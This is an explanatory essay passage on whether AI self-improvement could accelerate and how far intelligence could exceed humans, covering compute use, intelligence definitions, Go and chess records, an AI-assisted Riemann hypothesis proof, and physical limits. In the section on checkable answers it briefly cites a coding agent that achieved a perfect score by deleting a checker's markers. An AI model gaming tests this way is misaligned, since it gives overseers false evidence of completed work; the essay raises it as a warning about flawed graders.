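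Results from Gundlach and colleagues suggest that small experiments will work for some discoveries but not for others. A small experiment would have shown that the transformer was better than the LSTM, although it would have greatly understated the difference. But it could easily have missed the better balance between model size and data, which brought almost no advantage at the sizes where researchers had worked out the earlier rule for that balance.

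AI could also waste less of the compute it has. *ComputeWise* (Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents used their GPUs on a set of research tasks, in hundreds of tests on a simulated GPU that replayed recorded experiments. Only 52% of the GPU time went into work needed for the answer. Another 22% went into unnecessary work, and the GPUs were idle for the remaining 26%.

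Telling the agents to finish sooner or to keep every GPU busy did not solve the problem. A new scaffold that combined instructions with ordinary code removed more than 80% of the extra time the agents took to reach an answer. A company can make this large gain only once. Raising useful GPU time from 52% to 100% would be like having 1.9 times as many GPUs.

Choosing better experiments has more potential, because one well-chosen experiment can make many others unnecessary. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Anthropic has an interest in this result, and it is hard to judge which of two decisions was better when nobody has carried out both.

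A stricter test would give people and AI the same budget and compare what they achieve. *TasteVal* (2026) gives an AI researcher 40 GPU-hours to get the best possible score on a problem. The AI chooses the experiments and interprets the results, while a separate agent writes and runs the code, which helps separate skill at choosing experiments from skill at programming. If AI became much better than experts on budgets like this, the argument that scarce compute slows self-improvement would be weaker, at least for research that works at small scale.

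### Data and answers that a computer can check

AI also learns from data, and a faster research loop does not automatically supply more of it. Cunningham and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most apparent progress in algorithms is really progress in data. They also cite the opposite view, that better algorithms mainly help models learn more from the data they have. If so, a data shortage would matter less. Gundlach and colleagues did not test different datasets, so their experiments cannot settle which view is right.

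More thought could still produce better data. Cunningham and colleagues expect only a one-time gain from removing poor text before pretraining. They are more optimistic about the data used afterwards, such as collections of practice problems, because AI systems could help design new ones. But some information is not in any existing text. Ord mentions skills that people cannot easily put into words and knowledge that depends on a particular situation. An AI system might have to collect such information from the world, where the pace of events would limit how quickly it could do so.

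Practice problems also need answers that a person or a program can check. In a common training method, a model attempts a mathematics problem many times, a program marks the answers, and training adjusts the weights to make the successful attempts more likely. The program can mark millions of answers without human help. Nobody has a comparable program for judging a legal strategy or a five-year research plan.

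Ord thinks performance may therefore stop improving on work without checkable answers, even with unlimited compute. Another AI model could grade the work, but training then rewards whatever that model grades highly, including work it grades highly by mistake. The coding agent that got a perfect score by deleting the checker's markers shows how badly a flawed test can misdirect a system. Breaking hard work into steps that a computer can check is a partial remedy, though this may be easier for writing software than for choosing research directions.

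### Temporary spurts

AI could speed up one part of model development enormously while the rest hardly improved. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. When that process becomes twice as efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 75. The next two doublings reduce it to 62.5 and then 56.25. The total never falls below 50, so training overall can become at most twice as efficient.

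Delays and shortages can slow the loop even if the improving process follows Solomonoff's model and reaches infinite efficiency after four years. These limits explain the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues expect. During a spurt, the loop could pass every test for self-sustaining acceleration.

Once the other process accounts for most of the cost, it becomes the most valuable one to improve, so a company would move people and agents to it. Another spurt could follow if AI had become good enough to improve that process too. Progress might then alternate between fast and slow periods, which outside observers could mistake for the beginning or end of an intelligence explosion.

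Cheaper ways of running AI could produce a related spurt, because they let a company use more AI researchers, who may then find even cheaper ways of running AI. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop could push overall progress past the threshold even if the main loop fell short. But this requires extra agents to keep finding better training methods, and on the NanoGPT speedrun their gains soon slowed sharply. If extra agents stopped improving training altogether, AI could become cheaper at an accelerating rate without becoming more capable any faster.

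### Acceleration in AI research alone

The narrow acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues describe is possible because the loop needs only AI that is good at improving AI, which they call narrow capability, and not the broad capability that contributes to the wider economy.

Suppose each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes half as long as the one before and adds the same amount to AI's skill at research. Each doubling may still add less to broad capability than the last, as easy gains run out. If each adds 70% as much as the last, broad capability still accelerates, because 70% of the gain arrives in half the time. If each adds only 40% as much, broad capability improves more and more slowly while AI research speeds up without limit.

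Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term. They expect it in software, games, mathematics and related fields, where a computer can check the results. AI might solve famous mathematical problems and help design new materials while making slow progress in less tidy work.

Current models need far more examples than people do to learn a new skill, and they usually stop learning once training ends. A system that was good only at improving algorithms might find a method that learns from a few examples and keeps learning on the job. Cunningham and colleagues point out that such a discovery could quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress, because the new models could learn messy skills where they are deployed. But the discovery would have to come from agents whose known contributions to training methods have so far been mostly small, and its value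 might be visible only in a large, expensive model.

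## What it means to exceed human intelligence

A narrow acceleration could make AI far better than people at improving algorithms without producing superintelligence, which by Bostrom's definition must greatly exceed humans in virtually all domains of interest. That definition is hard to apply because there is no agreed scale for how much one intellect exceeds another, and current systems are superhuman in some domains but fall short in others.

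### Speed, numbers and quality

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described three forms that such an intellect could take:

- **Speed superintelligence** can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster.
- **Collective superintelligence** consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation.
- **Quality superintelligence** is at least as fast as a human mind and also much cleverer.

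The table compares a researcher who thinks 1,000 times as fast as normal with a team of 1,000 ordinary researchers.

| Task | One ordinary researcher | One researcher, 1,000 times as fast | 1,000 ordinary researchers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 separate cases, one year each | 1,000 years | 1 year | 1 year |
| 10 steps, one year each, each building on the last | 10 years | 3.65 days | 10 years |
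| A problem that needs an idea no ordinary researcher would have | Never | Never | Never |

A team can divide separate cases among its members, but when each step depends on the one before, they have to wait for one step to be finished before starting the next. Real teams would also lose time coordinating, and a very fast thinker would spend most of its time waiting if the work involved slow experiments.

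Only quality helps with the last task, and quality is the hardest form to define. In principle, a clerk could find any proof by writing out every possible string of symbols and checking each one. But a proof of 1,000 symbols from an alphabet of 50 is one of about 10<sup>1,699</sup> possible strings. A clerk who worked a million times as fast would still need as long as the first clerk would take to check about 10<sup>1,693</sup> strings. A cleverer mathematician does better by choosing where to look, and nobody has a unit for measuring that skill.

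Bostrom relied mostly on comparisons with animals. A chimpanzee that thought faster, or had more companions, would still not learn algebra, and humans may lack other abilities in the same way. The analogy is reasonable, but it does not provide a test for telling better thinking from faster or more plentiful thinking. If a machine solves a problem that people have failed to solve, the solution may come from a better idea or from the equivalent of thousands of years of ordinary work. Bostrom thought the distinction would matter less in the long run, because any of the three forms could eventually develop the other two.

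### A formula for intelligence

The computer scientists Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter tried to define intelligence without reference to humans. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they described it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned this into a formula:

*Υ*(*π*) = Σ<sub>*μ* ∈ *E*</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

- *π* is the agent, meaning anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions.
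- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and that never pay more than 1 in total reward. *μ* is one of these environments.
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- *K*(*μ*) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates the environment.
- Σ adds up the results for every environment, and *Υ* is the agent's score.

Simpler environments get more weight. One that needs a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, while one that needs 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Suppose there were only two environments, with programs of 3 and 6 bits. An agent that earned 0.8 in the simpler one and 0 in the other would score 0.8/8 = 0.1, more than an agent that earned 0.5 and 1, which would score 0.5/8 + 1/64 ≈ 0.08.

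The formula applies equally to a person, a chess program or a thermostat. But nobody can calculate the score exactly. Proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter program, including those that are still running and may never stop. Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine which programs will stop. Legg and Joel Veness later estimated the score for simple agents by testing them on a random sample of short programs with a time limit. Their estimate ranks agents on the sampled environments, which may have little in common with scientific research.

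A deeper problem is that an environment's weight depends on the choice of reference machine. A program that is short in one programming language may be long in another. The difference is limited, because a fixed-length interpreter can translate between the two languages, but if that interpreter takes 100 bits, the weight of an environment can change by a factor of 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>.

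Jan Leike and Hutter himself showed how much the choice of reference machine matters in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). For any behaviour that a computer can carry out, however foolish, one can choose a reference machine that gives nearly all the weight to environments that reward exactly that behaviour, so the behaviour scores almost the maximum. They concluded that the measure is entirely subjective. A defender could insist on a simple, natural reference machine, but would then need to say what makes a machine natural.

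### Intelligence as efficient learning

Legg and Hutter's score doesn't depend on how an agent acquired its abilities, so an agent with an enormous table of correct answers could score as well as one that worked them out. In arguing against an intelligence explosion, François Chollet denied that intelligence can be fully general. His *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, taking into account what it already knew, how much practice it had and how different the new tasks were from the old ones.

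Chollet argued that skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can bring a program to almost any level of skill at a fixed task by giving it enough data or built-in knowledge. Suppose one program plays a new game well after 100 practice games and another needs 10 million to play equally well. Chollet would call the first more intelligent, provided that its designers had not built in knowledge of the game.

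It is unclear how to apply this definition to a language model that was trained on much of what people have written and then learns a new puzzle from three examples. The model looks very efficient if only the three examples count, but very inefficient if the trillions of words in its training data count too. A similar question arises for humans, whose brains were shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution. Ord describes the definition as capability per unit of input and notes that the inputs could also include the compute used for training or for answering.

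A system could exceed human intelligence on Legg and Hutter's view but not on Chollet's. For example, a machine that cured most diseases after learning from a thousand times as much data as any doctor would exceed human performance but not human efficiency. It would affect society whichever view is right. But efficiency itself matters for self-improvement, because a system that learns from few examples depends less on the data and experiments that slow the self-improvement loop.

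### Why "twice as intelligent" has no agreed meaning

People who agreed on how to rank every system might still disagree about how far apart the systems are. Ord thinks this problem is less widely recognised than the disagreement over definitions. He illustrates it with chess ratings, where every extra 400 points multiply a player's odds of winning by about ten.

Suppose a program gains 50 rating points a year. The table follows it for 24 years and leaves out draws.

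| Year | Rating | Odds of beating a player rated 2,000 | Share of games won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2,000 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 | 2,400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 16 | 2,800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 24 | 3,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The same progress is linear in the ratings, exponential in the odds and nearly flat in the share of games won. A player "twice as good" as one rated 1,600 could be rated 3,200 if we double the rating, or only about 1,720 if we double the odds. Doubling the rating is also arbitrary, because adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would not change any predicted result.

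A measure can even go to infinity without anything remarkable happening. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, an engineering measure of reliability. A system that fails on one task in 100 averages 100 tasks between failures, and one that fails on one in 1,000 averages 1,000. If the first system stops failing, its average becomes infinite, although its success rate has only risen from 99% to 100%. Ord compares this with an early description of black holes, in which the equations went to infinity at the event horizon. Physicists took decades to establish that the infinity resulted from the choice of coordinates.

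He thinks METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete half the time, behaves similarly. A system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of computer work in METR's tests, however long the task. It might still be bad at learning on the job or coming up with original ideas, and another system could be far better at harder tasks of the same kind.

Switching between ratings and odds cannot create or remove singular growth, because if a measure grows past every limit before a fixed date, so does its logarithm. But the switch can turn exponential growth into linear growth, so a claim that intelligence is growing exponentially means little without a stated measure. It is more informative to say that a machine does in an hour what takes an expert a week, or that it wins 99 games in 100.

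### How machines passed people at games

Games have fixed rules and clear winners, so they provide the cleanest record of machines passing the human level. In 1967 Mac Hack VI became the first chess program to compete in human tournaments, where it played like an ordinary amateur. Deep Blue beat Kasparov 30 years later. Magnus Carlsen's 2,882 is the highest rating any person has reached, while the best programs are now rated around 3,600. A gap of about 700 points corresponds to odds of more than 50 to 1. The comparison is rough, because the programs' ratings come mainly from games against each other.

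Programs crossed the upper part of the human range much faster in Go. In 2013 the program Crazy Stone beat a professional only with a head start of four stones. In October 2015 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver and colleagues, 2017) gives an Elo rating of 3,144 for the version that beat Fan and 3,739 for the one that beat Lee. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself. It reached 5,185 and won all 100 games against the version that had beaten Lee.

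AlphaGo Zero supports Chalmers's view that the human level is not a natural stopping point, at least for games. Its improvement did not slow near the level of the best human players, and it did not need to learn from human games. But a Go program can play millions of practice games against itself, with the rules determining who won each one, while a researcher trying to cure a disease has no comparable simulator.

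According to Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, AI can now beat people at games such as Go every time. This is true of ordinary play, but people have found ways to win at Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to defeat KataGo, a leading Go program. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The attacker led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured it. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the stones.

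People could also learn the trick. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked with the researchers, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play. Researchers later tried to fix the weakness by training KataGo on such attacks and by giving it a different architecture. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) reports that some defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers.

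The attackers were not strong players in general. A novice on the research team beat one of them, even though that attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and professionals would easily beat the novice. No single rating can describe all four. If ranking by one number can fail in a board game with one goal, it is even less likely to work for intelligence as a whole. A system can also be far better than people on average and still have weaknesses that an ordinary person can exploit.

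### The proofs of November 2026

AI has recently advanced as quickly in mathematics as it did in Go. Live Science reports that in October 2024 Meta announced a model that could find certain functions used to show that a moving system is stable. It succeeded on 10.1% of randomly generated problems, compared with 2.1% for earlier methods. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes OpenAI's mathematical work in 2026. In May, the company announced that a language model had resolved a well-known conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. In September it claimed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and in October it released 706 results at once.

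On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function, whose inputs are complex numbers (numbers with a real and an imaginary part). It states that every input at which the function equals zero has a real part of exactly 1/2, except for the negative even integers. If this is true, the number of primes below any given value is always close to the estimate from a known formula.

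Alpöge did not write a conventional paper. He published about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Mathlib is the standard library of mathematics in Lean. The communities checked four things:

1. Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, which experts had examined before, is correct.
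2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people had compiled it and obtained the same result.
3. The code proves exactly that statement. Two independent tools compared them.
4. Every step is valid. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the whole proof.

Checking the statement matters because a flawless proof is worthless if a definition in it has been quietly changed. *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026) reports that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard made this point before the checks were complete and put the chance that the proof was right at 98 to 99%.

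Andrew Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records a separate set of checks at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. All 175,187 modules of the code passed, and its main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland used Anthropic's Claude Code to run the checks, but the checkers are ordinary programs that anyone can run. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two of the checkers the Lean community uses have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof. An error could survive only if several independent programs had missed it.

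Other results announced on the same day have weaker support:

| Result | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge and Claude) | Verified by computer, but not yet fully understood by any person |
| Generalised Riemann hypothesis (same code) | Part of the checked code, but the communities' certificate is for the original hypothesis |
| New Navier–Stokes result (Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster) | Announced, but not covered by that certificate |
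| Riemann hypothesis (Alessandro Masullo, without AI) | Incomplete draft of about 900 pages, still under examination |

The generalised hypothesis extends the original to a family of related functions. Understanding AI calls the new Navier–Stokes result stronger than the one OpenAI released in September.

In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts that the proof of the original Riemann hypothesis has been formally verified, but expects the path to "rigorous human understanding" to be arduous. The institute offers $1 million for each of seven problems, including this one. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) explains that the prize rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The institute's president told the BBC that it had not decided whether to award the prize, according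 to The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*.

Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, reports that one team compressed the proof to about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original. If that is right, the proof may become easier to follow, and a person could eventually read it.

### What the proof shows about Claude

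Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks. By his account, he chose promising directions while Claude proposed and developed the arguments, and near the end it "far outpaced" him. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that some of Claude's technical advances went beyond his command of the mathematics. Alpöge works for Anthropic, which went public that week. His employer's interests cannot affect the proof's validity, which anyone can check, but outsiders have only his word for how he and Claude divided the work.

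It is also unclear from the proof which of Bostrom's three forms Claude's advantage resembles. Claude may have found an idea that people would not have had, or it may have tried a huge number of ordinary ideas very quickly. A shorter proof that people understand would help to settle this, as would Masullo's draft, the product of nearly 12 years' work. If he can fill its gaps, the hypothesis was within reach of an unaided person, and AI's advantage was at least partly speed.

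Mathematicians disagree about how much of their subject Claude has mastered. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks people will remember the proof as the moment AI overtook humans in arguably the hardest kind of thinking. Eugenia Cheng, quoted in The Week, compares it to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, a feat of engineering but not of mountaineering. Masullo's former adviser, Brian Conrad, criticised Alpöge for releasing a proof he did not fully understand. Finding a proof and explaining why a theorem is true are different abilities, and Lean checks only whether a proof is correct.

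### Strong in mathematics, weaker elsewhere

People had long treated proving the Riemann hypothesis as a sign of much broader ability. Understanding AI notes that Bostrom's 2014 book imagined a machine that turned the solar system into computing hardware to prove it. After Alpöge's announcement, Yudkowsky called it the result people had named in advance as the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Understanding AI also suggests that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast.

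Before Deep Blue, many people thought that a machine able to beat the world chess champion would need something close to general intelligence, yet Deep Blue could only play chess. Claude is far more versatile and can also write software and answer questions about law or medicine. But the difficulty of a task for people has again been a poor guide to its difficulty for machines.

AI's record in research is uneven in the same way. Agents using Claude Opus 4.8 could do the engineering for two machine-learning papers but could not reach results that the original authors accepted. Some of this difference may come from the models, because Alpöge used an unreleased version of Claude that was probably more capable than Opus 4.8.

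The rest may come from how easily answers to different tasks can be checked. A computer can check whether a proof in Lean is valid, but it has no comparable check for choosing a research programme, running an organisation or raising a child. A system that was superhuman only where computers can check the answers would not meet Bostrom's definition, though it could transform mathematics and much of software engineering.

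## How far intelligence could rise above the human level

The human brain is probably not close to the best thinking device that nature allows, because biology limits its size and energy use. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, and the adult brain has to run on about 20 watts, because for most of human history people could not reliably find enough food to support a hungrier one. If the brain were close to the best possible, machines might surpass people and then stop improving almost at once.

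The brain's parts are also slow. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while the switches in a chip change state billions of times a second. The fastest nerve signals travel at about 120 metres per second and take roughly a millisecond to cross the brain. A signal moving at half the speed of light covers almost 200 kilometres in the same time, so a machine the size of a city could pass messages from end to end as quickly as a brain does.

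Evolution favoured traits that helped organisms leave more descendants, not the highest possible intelligence, and it had little time to improve the brain between the first farms and the first computers. Bostrom suggested in *Superintelligence* that humans are probably the stupidest species capable of starting a technological civilisation, since they started one as soon as they could. People also differ greatly in mathematical ability although their brains have much the same size and energy supply, so better organisation alone must add some ability.

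None of this shows how far intelligence could rise above the human level. A larger or faster brain helps only if its extra capacity is organised for the task. An African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, but most of them are in the part of the brain that coordinates movement, and elephants lack human abilities such as algebra.

### Brains and chips

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, estimates how fast a computer would have to be to do everything a brain does. It measures speed in FLOP/s, the number of additions, multiplications and similar operations per second. Carlsmith's preferred method counts the signals crossing the connections between neurons, roughly 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> a second, and allows between 1 and 100 operations to model the effect of each.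 That gives a range of 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s.

Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second would be enough for a computer with the right software to match the human brain, and put the chance that it would need more than 10<sup>21</sup> at under 10%. He consulted more than 30 experts but warned that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question. His estimates describe the computing power that would suffice, not the number of operations the brain performs, and a more efficient program might need far less.

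The chip company NVIDIA lists its current Rubin processor at 4 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s for 16-bit calculations, and fits 40,000 of them into a 100-megawatt data centre. Dividing the whole site's power by the number of chips gives 2,500 watts per chip. The table shows how much power Rubin chips would need to match one brain, which uses 20 watts.

| FLOP/s needed to match a brain | Rubin chips | Power |
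| --- | --- | --- |
| 10<sup>13</sup> | 1/400 of a chip | 6 watts |
| 10<sup>15</sup> | 1/4 of a chip | 625 watts |
| 10<sup>17</sup> | 25 | 62,500 watts |
| 10<sup>21</sup> | 250,000 | 625 megawatts |

Nobody knows whether the best chips are already more efficient than the brain or still thousands of times less efficient. By Carlsmith's middle figure, the brain is about 31 times more efficient. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the energy efficiency of AI hardware has been improving by roughly 40% a year. At that rate, the gap would close in about ten years. Lower-precision arithmetic would close most of it sooner, because the same chip does almost nine times as many operations per second when it trains with 4-bit numbers.

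Energy efficiency limits machine intelligence less than it limited brains, because machines can use more power. By the middle estimate, the 100-megawatt site computes as fast as 160,000 brains, although the same electricity could power five million brains.

Speed alone is also not enough. Carlsmith pointed out that in 2020 the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion, could perform 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. If his range is right, a machine with enough raw speed existed then, but nobody knew how to program it to do what a brain does. It would also have needed enough memory and fast enough connections to it, which his estimates leave out.

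### What physics permits

Physics does set limits on computing, but they are extremely far away. Three of them are well known:

| Limit | Formula | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a bit | *kT* ln 2 | 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules at 27°C |
| Bremermann's limit on processing speed | *mc*²/*h* | 1.36 × 10<sup>50</sup> bits per second for 1 kg |
| Lloyd's limit on logical operations | 2*mc*²/*πħ* | 5.43 × 10<sup>50</sup> per second for 1 kg |

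Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, *T* is the temperature above absolute zero, *m* is the computer's mass, *c* is the speed of light, *h* is Planck's constant and *ħ* is *h*/2*π*.

In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer derived the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, which means resetting it to 0 whatever its value was. The laws of motion preserve information, so the old value must pass into the random movement of nearby molecules as heat. A Rubin chip uses about 6 × 10<sup>−13</sup> joules per 16-bit operation, enough to erase 220 million bits at Landauer's minimum. If each operation had to erase 1,000 bits, chips could still become about 200,000 times as efficient. That would take 36 years if efficiency improved by 40% a year.

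Carlsmith used the same principle to estimate an upper limit on the brain's computation. At body temperature, the brain's 20 watts can power no more than about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bit erasures a second. This is one reason he doubted that matching the brain would take more than 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s, though he did not consider the argument conclusive.

A computer could in principle go below Landauer's minimum by never erasing anything. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can be done entirely in reversible steps, so that one could work back to the starting point. A practical machine would still have to correct errors, which involves erasing them.

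The energy in matter limits how fast it can compute. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the physicist Seth Lloyd imagined an "ultimate laptop" that weighs one kilogram and fills one litre. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy *E* takes at least *πħ*/2*E* to move from one state to a distinguishable one, so it can perform at most 2*E*/*πħ* operations a second. Lloyd set *E* to the total energy of the laptop's mass, *mc*², or about 9 × 10<sup>16</sup> joules.

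Hans-Joachim Bremermann calculated his limit in the 1960s, and Lloyd notes that later physicists criticised him for misreading the uncertainty principle. The correction made little difference, as Lloyd's limit is exactly four times Bremermann's. Lloyd's limit applies to any arrangement of the machine. Dividing the energy among a million times as many switches makes each one a million times slower, so the total speed stays the same.

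Lloyd did not claim that anyone could build this laptop. It would contain as much energy as a 20-megaton bomb releases, and it would have to use all of that energy for calculation without losing control of any particle. An ordinary laptop is slower because nearly all its energy is tied up in the mass of its parts and because it uses billions of electrons to store one bit.

If a brain performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, the ultimate laptop is as fast as 5 × 10<sup>35</sup> brains. This figure measures computing capacity, not intelligence. Even with the best possible program, the extra speed would help a great deal with some problems and hardly at all with others.

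### Problems that outgrow any computer

Some problems get harder so quickly as they grow that faster hardware hardly helps. Suppose a planner has to make yes-or-no choices, such as whether to open each factory, and can find the best plan only by checking every combination. Ten choices give 1,024 combinations, and every further choice doubles the total.

If checking a combination took one operation, NVIDIA's 100-megawatt site could check every combination of about 92 choices in a year. A million such sites could check every combination of about 112 choices. The ultimate laptop, which is more than 10<sup>30</sup> times as fast as the single site, could do the same for about 193.

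A clever planner can often avoid checking every possible plan. In 2006 mathematicians found the shortest route through 85,900 points in the layout of a microchip, although the number of possible routes has hundreds of thousands of digits. They proved that whole groups of routes could not contain the shortest one, so they did not have to examine the routes in those groups individually. For many practical purposes, a plan within 1% of the best is just as good and far easier to find.

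No one knows whether such shortcuts always exist for a huge class of problems, including the general form of this one. Mathematicians have proved that some other problems have no such shortcuts. In chess played on larger and larger boards, for example, the time needed to play perfectly must grow exponentially with the size of the board, under suitable rules. Even an arbitrarily intelligent machine would face this growth, but it would only need to play better than its opponents, which rarely requires perfect play.

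### Chaotic systems

A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. The weather is the usual example. Suppose that errors in a temperature forecast double every two days, that today's measurements are accurate to 0.1°C and that the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches 3.2°C. The error has to double five times, so the forecast is useful for ten days. In general:

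length of useful forecast = doubling time × log<sub>2</sub>(largest acceptable error / starting error)

Thermometers 1,000 times as accurate would extend the forecast by only ten doublings of the error, or 20 days, and thermometers a million times as accurate would extend it by 40 days. In the real atmosphere the gain would probably be smaller, because errors in small eddies grow much faster than errors in large weather systems. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that this limits how far ahead detailed forecasts can reach, however good the measurements are, and estimates since then have mostly put the limit at around two weeks.

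A superintelligence would find it nearly as hard as today's forecasters do to predict whether it will rain in Paris on a particular afternoon three months away, because better reasoning cannot supply measurements that nobody took. It could still predict averages, such as Paris's typical April rainfall. It might also make the forecast unimportant by designing buildings and crops that do well in any weather. Chaos can also make a system easier to steer, because a small push at the right moment has large effects, but choosing that push requires knowing the system's state very accurately.

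Ord adds that "agentic domains", situations that depend on what other thinking beings decide, may also be intractable to predict. Someone who learns of a prediction about their behaviour can choose to do something else.

### Facts that only experiments reveal

Other questions are hard because the data needed to answer them don't exist yet. Suppose researchers want to know whether a drug reduces deaths from heart disease over five years from 10% of patients to 8%. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting this difference needs about 3,200 patients in each group, and it takes five years because researchers have to follow the patients for that long. Faster thinking would shorten the planning and analysis, which take months.

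Intelligence would help much more with choosing the drug. If one candidate in ten works and a company tests them one after another, it will need ten five-year trials on average, or 50 years. A researcher who could always pick the right candidate would need only one trial. That would make the search ten times as fast, and further insight could speed it up more only by shortening the trial.

Researchers can sometimes shorten clinical trials. In the 1990s, doctors learned that the amount of HIV in a patient's blood predicted how the disease would develop, so they could judge new drugs within months instead of waiting for patients to fall ill or die. But they could rely on this only because earlier studies had followed patients for years. A very good simulation of the body might one day replace some trials in the same way, once enough experiments had confirmed that it was accurate.

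### Diminishing returns from scale

For neural networks, researchers can measure how much an increase in compute buys. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and fitted a **scaling law**, a formula relating a model's error to its size and the amount of text it learned from. The error, or loss, measures how surprised the model is on average by the next piece of text. If developers divide their compute between model size and data in the best way, the fitted formula becomes approximately:

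loss = 1.69 + *a* × *C*<sup>−0.154</sup>

*C* is training compute and *a* is a constant. The loss cannot fall below 1.69, however much compute is used, because people do not write predictably enough for anyone to guess every word. The table shows the factor by which the developer must multiply training compute for each further fall of 0.1 in the loss.

| Loss above the floor | Increase in compute |
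| --- | --- |
| From 0.8 to 0.7 | 2.4 times |
| From 0.7 to 0.6 | 2.7 times |
| From 0.6 to 0.5 | 3.3 times |
| From 0.5 to 0.4 | 4.3 times |
| From 0.4 to 0.3 | 6.5 times |
| From 0.3 to 0.2 | 14 times |
| From 0.2 to 0.1 | 90 times |

Going from the top of the table to the bottom takes about 740,000 times as much compute. The exact numbers are uncertain. When Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the same data in 2024, they got a higher floor and a steeper curve, which would reduce the last step from 90 times as much compute to about 50 times.

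These are severe diminishing returns in loss, but loss is not a scale of intelligence, and a small fall can matter a great deal. An agent that makes a fatal mistake on 1% of steps has an even chance of completing a 69-step task. Halving its error rate to 0.5% doubles that length to 138 steps, and halving the rate again doubles the length again.

A scaling law describes one set of methods. A better architecture or training procedure can reach the same loss with less compute, and a system that learned from experiments or practice problems would not be confined to predicting what people write. The law shows that simply building larger models brings smaller and smaller gains for the compute used, but we can't use it to predict where the methods themselves will stop improving.

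### Marginal returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, combined several of these limits in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He proposed asking how much faster a task would go if the people or machines doing it were cleverer and everything else stayed the same, much as economists ask how much more a farm would produce with one more worker and the same land.

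Amodei listed five things that can hold a task back when intelligence is plentiful: the speed of the outside world, missing data, the intrinsic complexity of chaotic systems, human rules and institutions, and the laws of physics. Particle physicists, for instance, have many ingenious theories but too little data to choose between them. He doubted that they would do drastically better if they were superintelligent, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

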